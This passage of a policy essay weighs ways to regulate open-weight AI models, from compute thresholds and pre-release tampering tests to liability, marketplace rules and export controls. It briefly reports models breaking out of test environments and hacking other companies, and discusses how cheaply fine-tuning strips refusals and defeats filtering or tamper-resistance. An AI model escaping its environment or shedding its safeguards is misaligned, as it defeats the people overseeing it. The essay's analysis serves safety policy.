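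A safety margin can reduce these errors. Suppose legislators believe that models become dangerous once they are as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP. Suppose they also believe that improvements after pretraining can raise capability as much as increasing training compute by a factor of up to 20, the top of the range Heim and Koessler cite. They would then set the threshold 20 times lower, at 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter model would exceed it, and its developer would have to test the model with the best known improvements applied.

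The margin has two drawbacks. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $350,000 at the earlier rental price, so the rule would reach small companies and some university groups. The margin would also be temporary. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, they would cancel out a factor of 20 in about three and a quarter years, even if nobody finds a new way to improve released models.

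Thresholds could not work on hobbyists themselves, whatever the margin. A threshold low enough to cover the example's fine-tuning run would also apply to anyone who trained a model on a gaming computer for a couple of hours, regardless of what they were making.

### A fixed number in a moving field

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, when very few models had crossed it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to cross it within months. As chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them, training runs of that size become ordinary, and the rule extends to models further and further behind the best.

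Those models are also more capable than the ones the EU had in mind. As mentioned earlier, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. Over three years, the first trend amounts to a factor of 125 and the second to a factor of 16.

A regulator would therefore have to raise a 2023 threshold of 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^27 to keep covering only the frontier, or lower it to about 6 × 10^23 to keep covering every model with the abilities of a 2023 frontier model. The trends are rough, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 2,000, so legislators would have to choose between these aims even with better estimates.

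The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects this standard to rise as models improve. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier may therefore never meet it, even if it can do everything that justified strict rules for a closed model six months earlier. Hooker's suggestion to move thresholds with the distribution of current models has the same weakness.

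Most of the political pressure is to raise the threshold. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which updates details of an existing law without a full legislative process. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. It can revise the 10^23 line and the one-third rule more easily, since both come from its own guidelines.

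American states have less flexible arrangements. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, considering the views of the open-source community and others, but only the legislature can change the threshold. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will include any recommended changes in its annual reports from 2028. The office can also make rules under the law, but the 10^26 threshold is written into the statute.

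American export officials kept raising their limit on computer speed as computers on the market exceeded it, and raising an AI threshold would be just as easy to justify each time. A higher threshold would not change hobbyists' own duties. But if the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a developer releasing a model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would no longer automatically have to assess what people could modify it to do.

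## Rules that do not depend on training compute

Governments can also regulate open-weight models without counting FLOP. A rule can apply to developers before they publish weights, to the websites and cloud companies that distribute and run models, or to how people use the models. The later a rule applies, the more people it has to reach. Only a few companies pretrain strong base models, but anyone with a graphics card can modify one.

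### Testing for what users will add

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it by fine-tuning it to be as dangerous as possible. A law could require the same of any model that does well on a short initial test of, say, virology or hacking, regardless of its training compute. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such fine-tuning tests model tampering evaluations and consider them necessary for judging the real risk of open weights.

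These tests cover most of what hobbyists do with known methods, including removing refusals, and they impose no duties on hobbyists. Developers can afford the compute for them. Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter example model costs about $500,000 at the rental price used earlier, and 1% of that, spent on trying to make the model dangerous, would buy 15,000 times as much compute as the hobbyist in the example used. Expertise is harder to get. OpenAI had its own biology tests and help from SecureBio, while a university group releasing a small model may have neither.

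Testing still can't cover methods that people invent after a model is released, and it produces results only once the model exists.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists requests that include common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, stronger cybersecurity, and alignment evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI also wanted developers to monitor their models for misalignment and give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

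Stanciuc says that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI can monitor the closed models on its own servers, but nobody can monitor the copies of gpt-oss on other people's computers. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) finds the same mismatch in many policy proposals, which assume that one company controls a product's distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Slater writes that in recent California debates, open-source developers pointed out such problems and got lawmakers to change the text without giving up its safety goals.

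### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model's weights. If the developer filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, removing the refusals exposes much less.

The best-known test of this is *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then checked those documents with a small classifier model. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

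The filtered models did much worse on the filtered topics and as well as the others on unrelated tests. Filtering remained effective through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, which made it more than ten times as durable as existing safeguards added after pretraining.

By the 6ND rule, fine-tuning on 300 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. One gaming card could do that in a day and a half, and renting the compute would cost about $9. The filter's protection therefore comes from the difficulty of collecting the data rather than the price of computing. An attacker would need specialised text as long as 3,000 novels, and someone who can collect that already has access to most of the information they would get from the model.

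When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A search tool can therefore supply some of what a filtered model never learned. This gap in filtering matters for hobbyists because many of them use scaffolds.

Filtering has had mixed results elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that it works best for whole fields of science and engineering. It does little to change general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to obey a harmful request, or to remove knowledge of narrow scientific topics. OpenAI's filtering of biology documents had little effect on gpt-oss. In the protein models described earlier, fine-tuning that cost less than $80 reversed most of the effect of filtering. Filtering out hacking skills is especially difficult because models learn to attack and defend software from the same text.

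Filtering makes a model less useful to legitimate users when it removes harmless documents by mistake. The *Deep Ignorance* method saved compute by using an imprecise filter, which discarded many harmless documents, so a virology student would find the model less useful. A developer may also discover that a filter was too weak only when training ends, and then has to choose between releasing the model anyway and paying for another run.

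### Making weights resist tampering

Another approach leaves the data alone and trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning fails. The developer simulates attacks during training. If θ is the set of weights and a(θ) is what those weights become after attack a, the training minimises

L_normal(θ) − λ × average over attacks of L_harm(a(θ))

L_normal is the model's error on ordinary tasks, and L_harm is its error on dangerous tasks after an attack. Because of the minus sign, the algorithm searches for weights that keep the model bad at dangerous tasks even after someone has fine-tuned it. The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for this resistance.

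Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024 and reported that it survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested it and another defence, and found that small changes to the attack, some as minor as reordering the training examples, could break them. Defences trained against simulated attacks can fail against attacks that the simulation did not cover.

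Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make removing safeguards tedious, which could stop a casual user, but one skilled person can do the work and upload the result for everyone else. Tamper resistance might also hinder people who modify models for legitimate reasons, if a model that resists harmful fine-tuning also becomes harder to teach a minority language. Nobody could yet reliably comply with a law that required tamper resistance.

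### Permission to publish

In late 2026, members of Congress proposed letting the government stop an AI release. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. They published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

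*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that bill with two others, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
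| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The SAFE draft covers both the models a company releases and those it uses only internally. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capability. It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

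Supporters argue that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own products. "No industry gets to police itself," Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), pointing to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy said the bill would give developers clear rules and have outsiders check their work. Hashim and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the three. Their main complaint is that most of it, apart from the emergency power to halt a model, would take effect only after 18 months.

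Critics claim that the draft would end open-weight releases. Their argument is presumably that a regulator can later reverse its approval of a closed model but not of open weights, so a cautious official has reason to refuse open releases. An emergency order can make a company switch off its servers, but it does nothing about downloaded copies. A developer that remained liable for those copies would be safer if it published nothing.

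This seems right about the most capable American models and exaggerated about the rest. The bill is aimed at frontier models, and most models that hobbyists modify are some way behind the frontier. Many of the strongest base models also come from Chinese companies, whose publishing decisions Congress doesn't control. The most likely loss is a future American release close to the frontier. Hobbyists would then depend even more on Chinese developers.

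Similar ideas were circulating in the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in September on a legal duty to design models to prevent catastrophic risks, and on a power to block releases, with companies able to challenge those blocks in court.

People disagree about how often a government should use such a power. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that each rule should fall on whoever controls the decision it governs. He would block a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only when rules on products and their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. He concedes that irreversibility is the best argument against his view.

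Over the summer, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions on open weights. According to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, and Anthropic did not sign. An article in Tech Policy Press said that a ban would be a terrible idea but that the campaign against it went too far. It argued that ordinary use of open models carries foreseeable risks, so their developers should have to reduce those risks like anyone else.

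A less restrictive form of permission is staged release, in which a developer first offers a model through its own servers and publishes the weights later. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way, because users had downloaded its weights. A few months of hosted use would reveal some such problems while the developer could still fix them, and hobbyists would only have to wait. But it wouldn't reveal how the model behaves after fine-tuning.

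### Who pays for what a derivative does

Liability works without prior approval or inspections. If developers have to pay for the harm their models cause, they have a reason to take precautions that no official has thought of.

Open weights pose a difficulty because developers earn nothing from a download. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than 3 million a month. Suppose one download in 10 million leads to $10 million of damage, and the developer has to pay. The expected cost is $1 per download, or more than $3 million a month. A company selling a closed model could add that dollar to its price.

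Making the modifier liable instead would put the cost on the person who removed the safeguards. But many modifiers are anonymous, and few hobbyists could pay $10 million. Liability would mainly deter careful people with savings, who are unlikely to cause harm.

A compromise would make developers liable only for modifications they could have foreseen and didn't test for. Removing refusals would count as foreseeable, since it happens to nearly every popular model, but a technique invented a year later would not. This would support the testing rules described above without requiring developers to insure against everything strangers do. Courts would still have to decide what was foreseeable, and a small developer might not be willing to risk a lawsuit over it.

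### Marketplaces and payment companies

Most hobbyists share their work through a few sites, so rules for those sites can cover activity that no compute threshold can. The rules can also distinguish between types of models. For example, a site can remove models that generate images of real people but keep models that draw clothing such as hanboks.

In May 2025 Civitai, an image-model site, banned models of real people after pressure from the companies that handled its card payments. The pressure worked because the site itself needed income. Cutting off payments was never likely to discourage the uploaders, since tips to people who made celebrity models had totalled only about $1,500.

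Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, whose rules already required the consent of the person shown. That is about a seventh of the 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai at the end of 2024. The comparison is rough because other models may have moved to private groups or less visible sites, but it suggests that the ban made most of the celebrity models harder to find.

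Names and labels make enforcement easy at first. Casper and colleagues found thousands of language models that people had fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, many of them openly described as "uncensored". If sites started deleting these models, uploaders would choose other names, much as Civitai's users avoided explicit tags. Sites would then have to test models, which takes far more work than searching for a word.

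Payment companies are poor regulators. They answer to banks and advertisers more than to courts, and a site that fears losing card payments may remove more than anyone asked it to. In July 2025, after payment companies raised concerns, the games site itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including legal ones.

Kang and colleagues interviewed image-model creators, who asked for clearer marketplace rules. Some already shared their work only in small private groups, where researchers and moderators cannot see it. Rules that seem arbitrary would probably push more people to do the same.

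### Banning conduct

A law can also prohibit certain uses of a model rather than regulate the model itself. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban is part of the July amendment to the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) and The National Law Review. It applies to a tool regardless of the size of the model behind it.

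It reaches companies that sell such apps much better than it reaches hobbyists. The AI Act's duties for users exempt people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and its duties for suppliers mostly concern commercial activity. A LoRA file also isn't an app, because it makes images only when somebody loads it into an image generator, which has many harmless uses.

Criminal law fills part of the gap. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. In the same year the British government introduced a bill that would make it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI model designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The offence would depend on the model's purpose, so it would cover a hobbyist's private fine-tune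 built for that use.

Such laws barely restrict legitimate users, because most people have no wish to do what they prohibit. Enforcement is harder, because the police usually learn of a fake image only after somebody has shared it and the victim has already suffered. Punishment is also a weak answer to a biological attack, since the attacker may not care about prison and the victims can't be compensated. Conduct rules suit common harms that are individually limited, but rare and catastrophic harms need earlier intervention.

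### Watching rented chips

People who rent data-centre chips leave records with the company that owns the chips. A government could require cloud companies to check customers' identities and report suspicious work. The Biden administration proposed reporting rules for cloud companies, but the rules never took effect, and President Trump removed their policy basis when he revoked the underlying order.

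Monitoring of this kind could detect a large training run but would have trouble with fine-tuning. The s1 project's final run took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and a run that removed a model's refusals would look much the same from outside. To tell them apart, the cloud company would have to inspect the customer's data, and hospitals and banks rent private machines to prevent that.

Companies that host models for customers see the text going in and out, so they are better placed to spot misuse, but only if they check for it. None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 stopped Epoch AI when it used the model to attack Firefox. A customer who did get blocked could also download a smaller model and run it at home, where neither kind of monitoring applies.

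### Export controls on weights

A government can require a licence to export model weights, as it once did for fast computers. The United States tried this in January 2025 with a rule covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except those whose weights anyone could already download. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, telling Anthropic that any foreign person's access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 required a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that the order left open whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. The security company Corgea reports that the government lifted the controls three weeks later.

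The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model any business could run regardless of borders, according to Lawfare. The downloadable Chinese model spread freely while closed American models were unavailable because of the American order.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Publication is the most obvious chokepoint, because a licence requirement can apply to a single company until the weights are published, after which anyone with a copy can make more.

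China's commerce ministry seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Hobbyists could keep the Chinese base models they have, but future releases of restricted technologies would still need a licence, which Beijing could later make harder to get.

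Without an exemption for published weights, export law could reach hobbyists directly. A hobbyist in Ohio who uploads a derivative model to Hugging Face makes it available in every country at once and cannot check who downloads it. An article in Just Security similarly argues that controls on open models would force developers to verify users' identities, which would destroy open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. Another Just Security article says export controls can gain time, but questions whether they can decide who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open weights and fine-tuning communities.

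Blocking imports is the other possibility. Lawfare describes reports that the Trump administration was considering trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Hugging Face is an American company, so the order could remove many hobbyists' best base models from the site where they look for them. People determined to get the files would find copies elsewhere, so universities and businesses, which have to obey the law, would lose more.

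### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assumes that dangerous abilities will spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she points out that an ability is expensive when it first appears but quickly gets cheaper, so stopping its spread would mean controlling ever smaller amounts of compute, with ever more intrusive surveillance. She proposes strengthening defences during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability.

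If better algorithms halve the compute needed for an ability every nine months, as the estimate given earlier implies, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP of training will take about 10^23 after seven and a half years. In practice, hobbyists get the ability within months, because somebody publishes the weights of a similar model and nobody else has to pay for the training. Distillation shortens the delay too. The delay therefore depends much more on companies' release decisions than on anything hobbyists do.

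Defenders differ in how much they can do with a few months. Software companies can fix flaws, as they did when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. DNA synthesis companies can start screening orders for dangerous sequences, and banks can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A hospital with old equipment may need years. Defenders against deepfakes have no time left to prepare.

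The approach places no requirements on hobbyists and takes no models away from them, and it protects against abilities whether they come from a base model, a modification or a foreign laboratory. Taxpayers and the organisations that have to improve their defences pay for it. It also depends on somebody noticing when a new ability appears, which is a reason to test frontier models and publish the results even if no one ever blocks a release. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, also calls for governments to prepare society for open-weight models, alongside technical safeguards and new standards.

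For some dangers, no defence that governments will fund in time is adequate. In those cases, delaying the release of weights and preparing for it are the same policy, because the delay makes the preparation possible.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), written by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for regulating companies. It suggests applying rules once a company crosses a threshold, such as a certain level of total spending on AI research and development. The rules would cover how the company manages risk in general, including its security, its internal use of unreleased models and its training methods.

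Regulating companies based on their total spending avoids several problems with compute thresholds. A company can't escape regulation by distilling a smaller model or moving its spending from training to inference, because all the spending counts. Total spending also changes more slowly than training methods do. Bank regulators similarly supervise a large bank as a whole, without setting a threshold for each loan.

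Hobbyists would fall far below the threshold. If it were $1 billion a year, the $7,800 that Weibo's team spent training VibeThinker-1.5B would be less than a hundred-thousandth of it. Pooled training projects and nearly all university groups would also fall below it.

American bills already lean this way. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenues above $500 million, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the same figure for large developers in the draft Great American AI Act. A July summary of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) sets out tiers of duties, each including those below it. Developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, which makes sense for a company but not for a person with a gaming computer.

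The main risk of a spending threshold is that it could miss a small company with a strong model. At the rental price used earlier, the compute for DeepSeek-V3.2's training run would cost about $3 million. The company's total spending is surely much higher, but a start-up that learned from others' published methods could stay under a high threshold and still release weights that worry regulators. Companies can also easily hide their spending or divide it among subsidiaries, and a foreign company may refuse to disclose it.

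A rule that applies to companies above a spending threshold doesn't cover derivatives that others make from their models either, unless it also covers the decision to publish. If it did, a large company would have to show how it had tested a model against later modification before releasing the weights, whatever the size of the training run. That would close the gap below 10^25 FLOP for companies like Alibaba and Google, whose smaller models hobbyists modify most. A regulator would still need a capability test to identify which releases from start-ups below the threshold are a concern.
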